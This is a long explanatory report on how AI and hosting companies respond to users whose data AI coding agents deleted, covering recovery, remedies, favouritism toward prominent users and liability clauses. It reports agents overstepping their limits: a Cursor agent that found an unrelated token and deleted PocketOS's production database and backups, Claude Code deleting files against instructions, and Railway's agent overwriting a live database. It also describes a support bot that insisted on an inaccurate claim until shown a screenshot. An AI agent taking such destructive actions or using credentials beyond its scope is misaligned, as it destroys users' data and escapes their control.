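When Gunarathne and colleagues were writing, no company had publicly admitted to ranking complaints by the customer's influence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did something similar when moderating posts. Under a programme called cross-check, it kept lists of users whose posts stayed up until someone had reviewed them again, even if they appeared to break the rules. Meta would have removed a similar post by most other users immediately. The programme covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

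Meta had a reasonable argument for reviewing some posts a second time. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021, later updated) says Meta built the system to avoid wrongly removing posts. At the time, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant about a million mistakes a day. If it couldn't check every decision twice, it had to choose which ones to recheck.

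Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from 2019, which found widespread favouritism in Meta's choices that was "not publicly defensible" and called the company's conduct "a breach of trust". After the Wall Street Journal revealed the programme in 2021, Meta asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds, for advice.

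The Oversight Board published its opinion in December 2022. Its summary, *Meta’s cross-check program*, concludes that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, although Meta had told the Board that it was meant to protect them. Business partners and government leaders had a clear route onto the lists, while journalists and civil society groups did not. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and the posts could do harm in the meantime. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate, which was the review's intended purpose.

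The Board's recommendations still allowed Meta to treat some posts differently. The 32 recommendations included public criteria for getting onto the lists, a way for users to apply, and enough reviewers to handle the work. The Board accepted that a large following can be a sign of public interest but said it should not be the only reason for extra protection. Meta says it kept a list-based review, which it renamed in April 2024.

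Cross-check could do more harm than executive outreach, because a harmful post that stays up can hurt other people, whereas a call to Shumer takes at most some staff time away from other users. But cross-check was a programme with lists that an outside body could ask about, and Meta had promised to answer the Board's recommendations publicly within 30 days. An executive who writes to a harmed user may be following no criteria and may leave no record, so outsiders would have much less to examine.

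### What people obtain when they contest an AI system

Attention matters to a harmed user mainly if it leads to a result. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases, drawn from incident records, earlier research and the news, in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. They included harmed individuals, campaigners, workers and regulators, and their methods ranged from direct appeals to protests and lawsuits. Using Bovens's definition of accountability, the paper treats these people as a forum demanding answers.

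Pi and colleagues list 16 cases in which organisations abandoned the system or project and another five in which they repaired the system. People received compensation or had their earlier position restored in only seven. The best known is Anthropic's settlement of at least $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had used from pirated copies. Pi and colleagues credit copyright law for that outcome, since it gave the authors access to a court that could make Anthropic pay.

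Publicity helped in some cases. When a user complained about a chatbot run by NEDA, an American eating-disorder organisation, a vice-president accused the user of making it up. The organisation acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence, and shut the chatbot down the same year. Pi and colleagues single this out as one of four cases that were resolved quickly. In all four, the harm was concrete, it was clear who had caused it, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. Media attention added pressure, but these conditions already favoured a quick resolution.

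In other cases, publicity achieved little. Google employees protested publicly against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract barred Google from withdrawing its services. Few people have a larger audience than Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, but her case over pornographic deepfakes of herself was still unresolved after more than two years.

Pi and colleagues conclude that visibility can add pressure but isn't enough without other conditions, such as a way to enforce the demand. Their 43 cases can't be used to measure how much visibility helps, because they selected all of them from public sources. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar complaints that never became public.

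None of these studies measured how AI companies choose which harmed users to answer. A company could measure this from its own records of users who reported deleted files. It could check whether the speed of its reply and what it gave each user varied with the size of the loss, the user's following and how much the user paid. Outsiders could make a rougher comparison using public posts. The airline results make it plausible that prominence helped Shumer, but they can't show that it did.

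### The case for answering well-known users first

There is a reasonable argument for giving well-known users more attention. Their posts reach engineers quickly and so give early warning of faults. They are often experts who can supply good logs. Once engineers fix a fault, the fix protects everyone, including people whose complaints nobody answered. If all this is true, forum users also benefit from OpenAI having looked at Shumer's case first.

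The alarm worked quickly in July, but OpenAI could have had an earlier warning, at least of the general danger, if it had treated the reports on its own forum as one.

Prominent complaints are also a biased sample of harms. Shumer, for example, used a different model and operating system from the first forum user. A fault that mainly affects beginners, such as people who don't realise what full-access mode allows, might never happen to anyone with an audience.

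A company's response may also reduce public criticism. People tend to go easier on a company that has helped them, so a prominent user who has had a friendly call from its president may not post an angry follow-up. There is no evidence that Shumer softened anything he wrote. Gunarathne and colleagues cite Gu and Ye (2014), who found that a public reply makes the customer who receives it more satisfied later, but makes complainers who see it and get no reply less satisfied.

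The point about logs is partly right, since Shumer had better evidence than the first forum user. But unknown users can have good evidence too, like the one who offered OpenAI a full session log. If OpenAI wants good logs, it can ask for them and put the reports that include them first, which would work better than going by follower counts.

Early testers know the product well, and the company already knows how to reach them. But testers who want to keep their early access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so even technically excellent reports from them can be a poor guide to how angry or badly hurt other users are.

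A fix protects only people exposed to the same fault. Stopping Codex from deleting the home directory by mistake would help many users, but it wouldn't have saved Bruno Lemos's database. It also wouldn't help anyone who has already lost files.

A company may help individual users privately to avoid fixing the problem for everyone. Pi and colleagues describe how Arkansas officials responded to a challenge over an algorithm that cut home-care hours. The officials made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit of the whole system. OpenAI didn't do this in July, since it promised safeguards for all Codex users. Still, private help sets no precedent, because the next user has no published terms to cite.

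### Unequal speed, remedies and influence

Well-known users may get a faster answer, a better remedy or more say in what the company fixes. Each of these advantages needs its own justification, and the argument about alarms and logs supports some much better than others.

Answering some users faster than others is fairly easy to defend, since no company can answer everyone at once. A company can reasonably start with users whose agent may still be deleting things, whose files might still be recoverable, or whose report suggests a danger to many others. A large following is at best weak evidence of any of these. A guide Twitter published for companies in 2015, which Gunarathne and colleagues quote, suggests a useful test, which is whether a company would be embarrassed if its criteria became public. A company could comfortably disclose that it gives priority to users whose agent is still deleting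 files, but probably not that it favors users with a million followers.

A slow answer can make deleted files harder to recover, because a user who keeps working on the disk may overwrite data that a recovery program could have saved. An AI company can therefore defend answering some people sooner only if it immediately sends basic instructions to everyone who reports a deletion, starting with advice to stop writing to the drive. An automated reply could do this at very little cost.

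Unequal remedies are much harder to defend. Gunarathne and colleagues use three principles of fair distribution from the psychologist Morton Deutsch: contribution, equality, and need. They argue that favouring influential customers violates all three, because having followers is neither a contribution to the company nor a need. Their argument about contribution is the weakest, since a prominent user may bring in other customers. But that would be a reason to pay them for promotion, and doesn't affect what the company owes them for lost files.

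A company can fairly do more for some harmed users than for others if, for example, those users lost more, paid for a higher level of support that anyone could buy, or, like Shumer, were trying a risky feature at the company's request.

A company is free to be generous, and helping Shumer took nothing away from anyone else. But it is unfair if the company refuses the same help to someone with a similar loss from the same fault. When the help is private, users can't tell whether this is happening.

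It's fair for users who send better evidence to have more influence over what gets fixed. A report with a clear log and a command that engineers can reproduce deserves more of their time than a vague one, whoever sent it. But the choice of what to fix affects every later user, and several reports of similar losses are evidence even when their logs are poor. The company should therefore also count the reports it can't yet explain and check whether its fix covers them. The Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta measure and publish how well cross-check worked. An AI company could publish how many reports of deletions it had received, through which channels, and how many it had traced to a known cause.

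## Recovering deleted data

A company can restore deleted data only if it can reach a surviving copy. OpenAI, for instance, had no copy of Matt Shumer's files. Whether a copy survives depends mostly on what was set up before the agent deleted the data, such as where the user keeps the data, whether deletions take effect immediately, and whether backups are separate from the original.

### What remains after a deletion

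When someone drags a file to the Recycle Bin or the Trash, the operating system only moves it, and they can move it back. The commands that agents run usually delete files directly. The file system then removes its record of where the file is on the disk and marks the space as free. The contents stay there until a program writes over them, and recovery software can search the free space for them.

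This method works fairly well on magnetic disks but much less well on the solid-state drives (SSDs) in nearly all current laptops. An SSD has to erase a whole block of memory before it can write over old data. Erasing is slow, so the drive erases unused blocks in advance. The operating system sends the drive a command called TRIM that lists the unused blocks. Windows normally sends it as soon as it deletes a file, while many Linux systems send it in a weekly batch. After that, many drives return only zeros for those blocks, even before physically erasing them, so recovery software can't find the deleted data.

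The Codex user's recovery program needed 18 days to look for 370 GB of deleted data. It might have recovered much of that data from a magnetic disk, but it could have found very little on an internal SSD. Companies should still first advise users to stop writing to the drive, since TRIM doesn't always reach it (many external drives never receive it), but they shouldn't imply that following this advice will bring the files back.

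A host has more options because it controls the disks. It can hold deleted data for a few days, take snapshots (records of a disk's contents at one moment) and keep copies in another building. Its customers depend on it for all of this. In May 2026, yura250292 lost a production database hosted by Railway. A laptop owner could have switched the machine off to keep the deleted data from being overwritten, but yura250292 had to beg Railway to prevent this, arguing in *Production Data Loss* (2026) that the contents were probably still on the disk.

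A model provider usually has no copy of the deleted data. It receives the text that passes between the model and the tool, which can include the contents of files the agent has opened, but an agent can delete a file without opening it. If an agent erases ten years of photographs with one command, the provider receives only the command and perhaps the name of the folder.

### PocketOS and Railway

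PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

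The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that Railway attaches to a database. It looked for a token, a password that one program uses to give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single deletion command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The agent had guessed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. The command deleted the database and its volume backups within nine seconds.

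Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. He wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, disagreed. He wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that its process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token for a different project would have stopped this deletion, but the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only manage domains.

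Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He also contacted lawyers and published an account of the incident, which had more than 6.8 million views within days. In it, he complained that he should have received a personal call from the chief executive.

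On Sunday Crane announced that he had been in touch with Cooper and that the data was back. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then, PocketOS had waited about two days since the deletion.

Cooper attributed the delay to the support ticket lapsing for more than 24 hours because staff thought the problem was being handled in direct messages. This is believable, and it complicates the case for executive outreach. Once a chief executive is talking to a customer, support staff may reasonably assume that he is better placed to help than they are. Crane probably lost a day as a result. He later said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's reply on Friday, unless Cooper knew about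 the deletion but not that nobody was working on the recovery.

### Whether all the data came back

Some reports describe three months of lost reservations and others a full recovery, mostly because of when their information dates from. Crane wrote about the missing months on Saturday, when PocketOS was running on its old backup, and news stories kept repeating the three-month figure after the data was recovered on Sunday. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery and mentioned no remaining gap.

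PocketOS therefore almost certainly got the three months of records back. It is less clear whether the restored copy included everything up to the deletion, and PocketOS would still have had to merge it with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend.

Railway also didn't make clear which copy it had used. According to Abdelwahab, customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data centre failure, even for customers who haven't scheduled any. The agent's command also deleted the entries for PocketOS's own backups, which made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Railway may therefore have restored a backup that was only hidden, or used a disaster copy. If it used a disaster copy, it could presumably do the same for customers who had never set up backups.

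Neither Cursor nor Anthropic is reported to have helped with the recovery, and neither could have restored the database, because neither had it. They could have explained the agent's behaviour, but Tom's Hardware found no statement from either company, and Anthropic had not replied to questions when Live Science published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Either company may have contacted Crane privately. The only public explanation from their side was the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

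### The same command eleven days earlier

Another paying Railway customer had already lost a production database through the same API command, with no agent involved. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, the customer described finding two conflicting volumes on one database and deleting the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer asked for any backup or snapshot that Railway might have in its own infrastructure.

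A Railway employee answered that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Deletions made in the dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window, but deletions made through the API did not. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. After the thread had been inactive for some time, Railway's software marked it as solved.

The cases of PocketOS and antjanlaban are more alike than those of Shumer and Bruno Lemos, since both customers used the same host and lost a live database to the same command in the same month. PocketOS had an audience of millions and got its data back, while antjanlaban got an explanation of the documentation. But PocketOS had volume backups, and antjanlaban may not have had any. Antjanlaban had also opened a second thread, where the matter may have ended differently. The support employee may not have known that a disaster copy could exist, which would be a failure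 of training rather than favouritism, though the harm to the customer would be the same.

Railway gave a similar answer to davidmreed in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*. A faulty import had led Terraform, a program that sets up cloud systems from a written description, to delete a volume. Railway said it could not recover volumes after "user-initiated deletions", including those triggered by Terraform. Yet Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* opens with this kind of accident, attributes it to the tools rather than the user's skill, and presents the 48-hour grace period as Railway's solution. A customer who had read it could easily have believed that the grace period covered Terraform too.

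### Delaying the deletion

After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A deletion command now schedules the deletion, and the customer can cancel it within two days. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirmed the change to volumes.

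Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would stop a bad deletion, whereas a delay only makes it reversible, and the live service may still go down in the meantime. But many companies use unattended scripts to create and delete cloud storage, and a text message would halt those scripts, while a delay lets them keep running. A delay also helps whoever made the mistake, and antjanlaban could have used it as easily as Crane.

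Railway's two-day window for restoring a deleted volume is rather short. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the window closes on Sunday afternoon, before many small companies have anyone back at work. Railway emails a restoration link, but this helps only if somebody reads the email in time.

The delay also protects data only when a volume is deleted. In May 2026, a customer who had "replaced" a volume asked Railway for help (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for one the customer had wiped, meaning emptied without deleting it. Someone in a panic is unlikely to know whether they have deleted a volume or wiped it.

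The delay also doesn't cover commands run inside a database. In May, docrocket-mad described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* how the owner of a children's science education business lost bookings and financial records this way. The owner had read about PocketOS and asked for the same check of the disaster backups. Someone replying in the thread refused because the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, an event in Railway's infrastructure, while this customer had run a valid command in a database that was still working normally.

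That distinction explains why the 48-hour delay didn't help, but it doesn't fully explain the refusal. If Railway had an offsite copy from the night before, it would have contained the lost tables, whatever command removed them the next morning. There may be practical reasons not to search disaster copies for every customer who runs a bad command, such as the cost or the risk of overwriting new data with old. Railway gave none in its reply, and said that the matter was "not about willingness to help". The owner accepted the answer, started trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log of changes, and told Railway that its article on PocketOS had made customers feel safer than they were.

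Railway's documentation is more cautious than that article. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to one common type of database, describes three kinds of protection. Volume backups are periodic snapshots. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous record of changes for about four weeks, so a customer can restore the database to the minute before a mistake. A dump is an export that customers make themselves and can keep anywhere. The guide warns that only a dump stored elsewhere survives the deletion of a volume or project. Another page, *Backups*, states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

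| What the customer lost at Railway | Does the 48-hour delay help? | What else could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted volume | Yes, through an emailed link | A dump stored elsewhere |
| A wiped volume | No | A dump stored elsewhere |
| Data deleted inside a working database | No | Volume backups or point-in-time recovery, if already switched on, or a dump |

The table omits disaster backups because Railway doesn't tell customers when they can ask for them, which lets Railway choose whose data to recover. It used them, or at least publicised them, for PocketOS, but its support replies to other customers don't mention them. When pernorrgren asked directly about hidden snapshots in *Volume data loss*, an automated reply in September 2026 said that recovery required features the customer had not enabled.

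### UniSuper and Google Cloud

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members and $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google, which hosted UniSuper's data, accidentally deleted the fund's cloud subscription and all the data attached to it. Members could not log in to their accounts from 29 April until 15 May 2024.

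UniSuper had kept its systems in two Google regions in case one failed, but Google deleted both. Because replication keeps a second copy matching the first, it protects data from a fire at one site but not from a command that deletes the original. A backup preserves an earlier state of the data, but it is safe only if the same command can't delete it too.

UniSuper had such a backup with another provider, and The Pragmatic Engineer credits it with saving the data. Google's incident report, published later that month, says that backups in Google's storage service also survived and helped with the restoration. According to the report, the deletion was narrower than early coverage described, affecting one of the fund's private clouds (a set of servers reserved for it) but not its wider Google account. Even with good backups and Google's help, UniSuper took about two weeks to recover, because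 a pension fund has many connected systems to rebuild, whereas Railway had a single database to restore.

UniSuper's chief executive, Peter Chun, and Google Cloud's, Thomas Kurian, gave an unusually direct public explanation in a joint statement on 8 May. A copy in a discussion posted by aarondf on Hacker News, a technology forum, shows that they apologised to members and that Kurian attributed the disruption to an "inadvertent misconfiguration". The Pragmatic Engineer suspects that UniSuper pushed Google into the statement and doubts that only one side was at fault. But Google's later report also attributed the error to its own staff, who had left a setting blank in an internal tool.

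Google could hardly blame UniSuper, since no UniSuper employee or agent had sent a deletion command. Railway could truthfully say that it had received a valid command from a valid token, and Cooper described the cause to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI", but Railway still restored the data and changed its API. UniSuper also had much more bargaining power than a small software company or anyone whose laptop an agent has wiped.

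Hosts can depend on other hosts. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS recovery, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Customers who want an independent backup therefore need to know whose computers their host rents.

### Undo features in coding agents

Coding agents have undo features of their own, but most cover the less dangerous mistakes. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025. The tool saves the code before each change so that the user can restore it. Anthropic said at launch that checkpoints covered edits the agent made with its editing tools but not shell commands. Cursor's checkpoints similarly record the agent's edits to a project and keep them on the user's computer.

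Checkpoints are useful when an agent has badly rewritten a working function. But in the worst losses, the agents ran shell commands or scripts. The agent that deleted 48,218 files used a script, and the one that emptied a Cursor user's drive used a Windows command. A checkpoint limited to edits would not have restored the data in either case. It also can't undo a command sent to somebody else's server, as happened at PocketOS. If the checkpoints are on the disk that the agent wipes, the user may lose them too.

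A tool maker could instead send deleted files to the Recycle Bin, which is easy for files the tool deletes through its own functions. It is harder when the model writes a script, because the script can call the operating system's deletion functions directly. The tool could replace the common deletion commands with safer versions, but a model has many other ways to delete a file, including overwriting it.

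Snapshots of the whole disk are more promising. Current Macs can take one in seconds without copying the files, and Windows has a similar feature that needs administrator rights. While a snapshot exists, the file system doesn't treat the deleted files' space as free, so TRIM doesn't clear it. A tool maker could offer to take a snapshot whenever a user turns on full-access mode. The snapshot would take up more space as files changed, and an agent with enough privileges could delete it. Still, a snapshot would probably have saved most of the files lost in the Codex thread.

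Another approach is to have the agent work on a disposable computer. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced in September that all customers could run coding agents in separate virtual machines, save checkpoints of the machines' files and copy a machine to try several approaches at once. If the agent wrecks the machine, the user discards it. But customers can also connect these machines to their live services and databases, and restoring a checkpoint recovers the machine's files but not any data the agent has damaged in those databases.

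For databases, point-in-time recovery is the best of these features. Customers have been able to run it with one command since September, according to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026). It puts the recovered data in a new database beside the damaged one, so a mistaken recovery doesn't destroy anything further. But it can only go back to times after the customer switched it on, and it isn't available to everyone.

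*Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, July 2026) reported that Railway's own agent had overwritten a live database. The customer had asked it to add a new program to a project, and it connected the program to the existing database instead of the new database. Abdelwahab had written in April that the agent asks the user to review all destructive operations. But connecting a program to a database doesn't look destructive, so a review might not have caught the mistake.

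Railway's support bot told this customer, who was on the Hobby plan, to switch on backups in future. The customer replied that the plan didn't include them, and the bot insisted that it did. After the customer posted a screenshot, the bot apologised and agreed that these backups were only for the more expensive Pro plan. It still refused to restore anything, because Railway does not restore data after "user-initiated actions", which the bot said included "actions taken by the Agent on your behalf".

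This rule is harsh when the same company provides both the agent and the hosting. Treating an outside agent's command as the customer's own makes some sense, because Railway can't tell the two apart. But here Railway supplied the agent, and the customer says it did something they hadn't asked for. If a company sells an agent with no undo feature to customers who can't buy backups on their plan, it should at least look for a surviving copy of the data when the agent makes a mistake.

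### What each company can do after a loss

A host can do the most. It can stop its systems from overwriting the disk, cancel a scheduled deletion, and look for copies the customer can't see. It has to stop the overwriting first, before anyone decides whose fault the loss was, because the data may be unrecoverable by the time they agree. The host can also tell the customer within hours whether any copy exists. Even a prompt "no" would have helped Crane, because he could have planned around it.

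A tool maker that stores no user data can't restore a personal disk from its own servers. It can still advise users based on their system, including whether TRIM makes recovery unlikely, and help them find whatever the tool saved locally. Claude Code and Codex, for example, keep session transcripts on the user's computer, and these can contain the text of files the agent read or wrote. A programmer may be able to rebuild recent code from them, unless the agent deleted the transcripts along with the rest of the home directory.

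A model provider may hold some of the same text on its servers. How much depends on the user's plan and settings, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps almost nothing. Even if no text is worth recovering, a record of the commands can show which folders the agent deleted, and so what to search for. A user would also need this record as evidence for a claim, which is why the Australian Codex user asked OpenAI to preserve it.

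Such records may not last long. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, says in its Slack app directory listing that it destroys outdated or unused customer data "at the earliest reasonable opportunity". It also allows itself to keep data to resolve disputes. This is a sensible privacy policy, but it means the company should preserve the relevant logs as soon as it receives a complaint. If the complaint waits in a queue for a month, the company may routinely delete the evidence.

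Any of these companies can also pay a specialist laboratory to attempt the recovery. The laboratory may charge from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, with no guarantee of success, and can do little with an SSD that has already cleared the blocks that held the data. The company would have to approve the expense within a day or so, before anyone has investigated properly, but it could set a modest limit and pay without admitting fault. The first Codex user had spent only about 80 euros on a drive to hold whatever the recovery program found.

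When no copy of the data survives, a company can still pay for the work of rebuilding it. Crane spent a whole Saturday matching payments to car reservations, and his customers were doing the same by hand.

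## Refunds, credits and limits on liability in contracts

When nobody can restore the deleted files, the user may ask for money instead. What the user can demand depends first on the company's terms of service. These usually limit how much the company will pay for a customer's loss (a liability cap) and list losses for which it will pay nothing. Some laws override parts of these contracts, but a user who can rely only on the contract can expect very little.

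### What individual subscribers accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January and apply to individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI provides its services "as is", with no promise about their quality, and specifically doesn't promise that customers' content will be safe from loss. It refuses to pay for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. It caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more.

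OpenAI's exclusion oddly treats lost data as an indirect loss. A direct loss follows naturally from a failure, while an indirect one depends on the customer's circumstances. If an agent deletes a folder, losing the folder looks like a direct loss, and losing a client who needed its contents looks like an indirect one. A user could argue that the exclusion covers only the lost client. OpenAI would presumably reply that it named data to rule out that argument.

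Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, leave less room for argument because they exclude direct losses as well. They also cap Anthropic's liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is more. The cap would be unnecessary if the exclusion always applied, so it is probably a fallback in case a court refuses to enforce the exclusion, which Anthropic acknowledges could happen in some places.

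Anysphere, which makes Cursor, uses the same formula of six months' payments or $100 in its *Terms of Service*, and also provides its service "as is". The terms don't list data among the indirect losses they exclude, but they cover data in a separate clause on commands that run without approval.

Google was slightly more generous in the May 2024 version of its general terms for American users. It also disclaimed warranties, but capped its liability at 12 months' payments or $200, whichever was more.

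### What business customers get

Businesses get a few promises that individuals don't, but not always a higher cap on the company's liability. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all important respects. It capped its liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or deliberate misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026, and its *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same two exceptions from that version.

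If OpenAI documents a sandbox that keeps the agent inside one folder, and the agent deletes files elsewhere with the sandbox on, a business customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its promise that the product would work as documented. The claim would be much weaker if the customer had chosen full-access mode, because the documentation for that mode describes an agent without those limits.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have been in force since 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas. They exclude liability for lost data and cap Anthropic's liability at 12 months of the customer's payments, with no exception for gross negligence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a minimum cap for business customers, so a start-up that has spent $30 can claim at most $30, less than an individual subscriber could.

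Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers Cursor's business customers, has the strictest terms on lost data. (Its web page now carries the notice "Cursor is now Grok Build", but the contract still names Anysphere as the company.) Anysphere excludes liability for lost data, "whether direct or indirect", and makes customers responsible for their own backups. As written, gross negligence lifts the agreement's 12-month cap but not the exclusion of lost data, so a customer who proved gross negligence would still get nothing for the data.

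A user may not know which contract applies. Someone who uses Claude Code through an individual subscription comes under Anthropic's consumer terms, while someone who pays by usage through an API key comes under its commercial terms. If Claude Code deleted the same data for both users, the cap on liability, the exclusions and the place to bring a dispute would still differ.

### Who answers for what the agent does

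In its consumer terms, Anthropic defines "Actions" as things its services do on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software or processing data, and makes the user responsible for "all Actions". It warns that they may not "operate as you intended" and tells users not to rely on them without checking them independently. This is reasonable advice for a summary or a calculation, which a user can check before using, but much less useful for a deletion, which a user can check only after the files are gone.

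OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a newer clause about its personal agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features". The clause makes users responsible for what these agents do, including any purchases, and for setting limits and supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. Users must take any errors in purchases to their bank or payment provider. It isn't clear that the clause covers Codex. A separate clause for Codex deals only with the licences that may apply to the code it writes.

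Anysphere's clause is the most specific. Users who turn on automatic execution, which runs the agent's code without review, assume "all risks", including data loss. Anysphere undertakes to label the feature clearly. Users who approve each command still accept the risks of using the AI's suggestions under a more general clause. Anysphere added that wording on 19 June 2025, according to Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025).

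Companies that host websites and applications have begun to write similar clauses. Vercel told customers that they are responsible for the actions of any outside tool they give access to, and for those of Vercel's own AI features. Railway's support bot likewise treated a mistake by Railway's own agent as the customer's action.

It is reasonable to hold users responsible for an agent's actions in some situations, such as when they tell it to send spam. But a clause that covers every action also makes users responsible when the agent ignores their instructions. The developer who lost 48,000 files had told Claude Code to leave the working environment alone.

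Anthropic also requires individual users to cover its costs if somebody else brings a claim over their use of the service or actions the service takes. If a freelance programmer's agent deleted a client's database and the client sued Anthropic, the contract's wording would allow Anthropic to ask the freelancer to pay its legal bill. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations.

| Contract | Most the company will pay | Lost data | Disputes |
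|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' payments or $100 | Excluded as an indirect loss | Arbitration or small claims court |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Not named | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, individuals | 6 months' payments or $100 | Excluded, like all other losses | Courts in San Francisco |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' payments | Excluded | Arbitration |
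| Anysphere, individuals | 6 months' payments or $100 | User's risk when commands run automatically | Courts in two Texas counties |
| Anysphere, businesses | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Excluded, direct or indirect | Courts in two Texas counties |

### Where a user can take a dispute

OpenAI requires individual customers to use arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. They must first notify the company and allow 60 days for a settlement. They can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people think about suing a company that early.

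OpenAI also lets customers take individual claims to small claims court without arbitration or the 60-day wait. This is probably the best route for someone seeking a few hundred dollars, since filing is cheap and people usually appear without a lawyer. The customer would still have to overcome the exclusions and the cap.

Anthropic requires business customers to use arbitration and individuals to use the courts in San Francisco. Anysphere requires everyone to sue in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas, within one year for federal claims and two for state claims. For most users, travelling to either place would cost more than the liability cap allows them to recover. Anysphere also says it has no obligation to support individual users, so the helpful reply its staff gave on the Cursor forum was voluntary.

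OpenAI and Anysphere bar class actions, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint. This matters more than the choice of court, because a lawyer won't take a case worth $240 but might take one for a thousand people with $240 each at stake. OpenAI does let customers share some costs. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50.

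### Promises to defend customers against copyright claims

AI companies do accept some large risks for their customers. In an indemnity, a company promises to defend a customer against someone else's legal claim and pay the resulting bill. In late 2023, Anthropic followed Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering such protection for AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The companies generally don't offer it to users of free versions.

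OpenAI covers customers of its API and Enterprise plans against claims that the output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic and Anysphere make similar promises to businesses. None of the three applies its ordinary liability cap to these promises. A company that has paid Anthropic $5,000 could therefore get a copyright defence costing millions, but no more than $5,000 for any other loss.

None of the three offers an equivalent promise for what an agent does. A copyright indemnity only protects a customer from other people's claims, but a promise about agents would also have to cover the customer's own losses. If the car rental businesses had sued PocketOS over their missing bookings, a similar indemnity for agents' actions could have paid for the defence. To be compensated for the weekend it lost, PocketOS would also have needed a guarantee that the company would cover its own customer's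 losses.

The companies have some reason to treat copyright claims differently from damage caused by agents. Copyright claims depend heavily on how a company trained its model, which customers can't inspect or change, while the damage from an agent depends partly on the customer's permissions, backups and cloud credentials. Copyright claims are also relatively few, and businesses were worried enough about them that the indemnity became a selling point.

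The copyright promises already depend on how customers behave. OpenAI won't defend a customer who switched off its safety features or should have known that the output was infringing. A tool maker could write a similar promise for agents, covering files deleted while the sandbox was on and excluding full-access mode. Matt Shumer would have got nothing under those terms. The Codex user who reported a loss under default permissions might have had a good claim, if the logs supported it.

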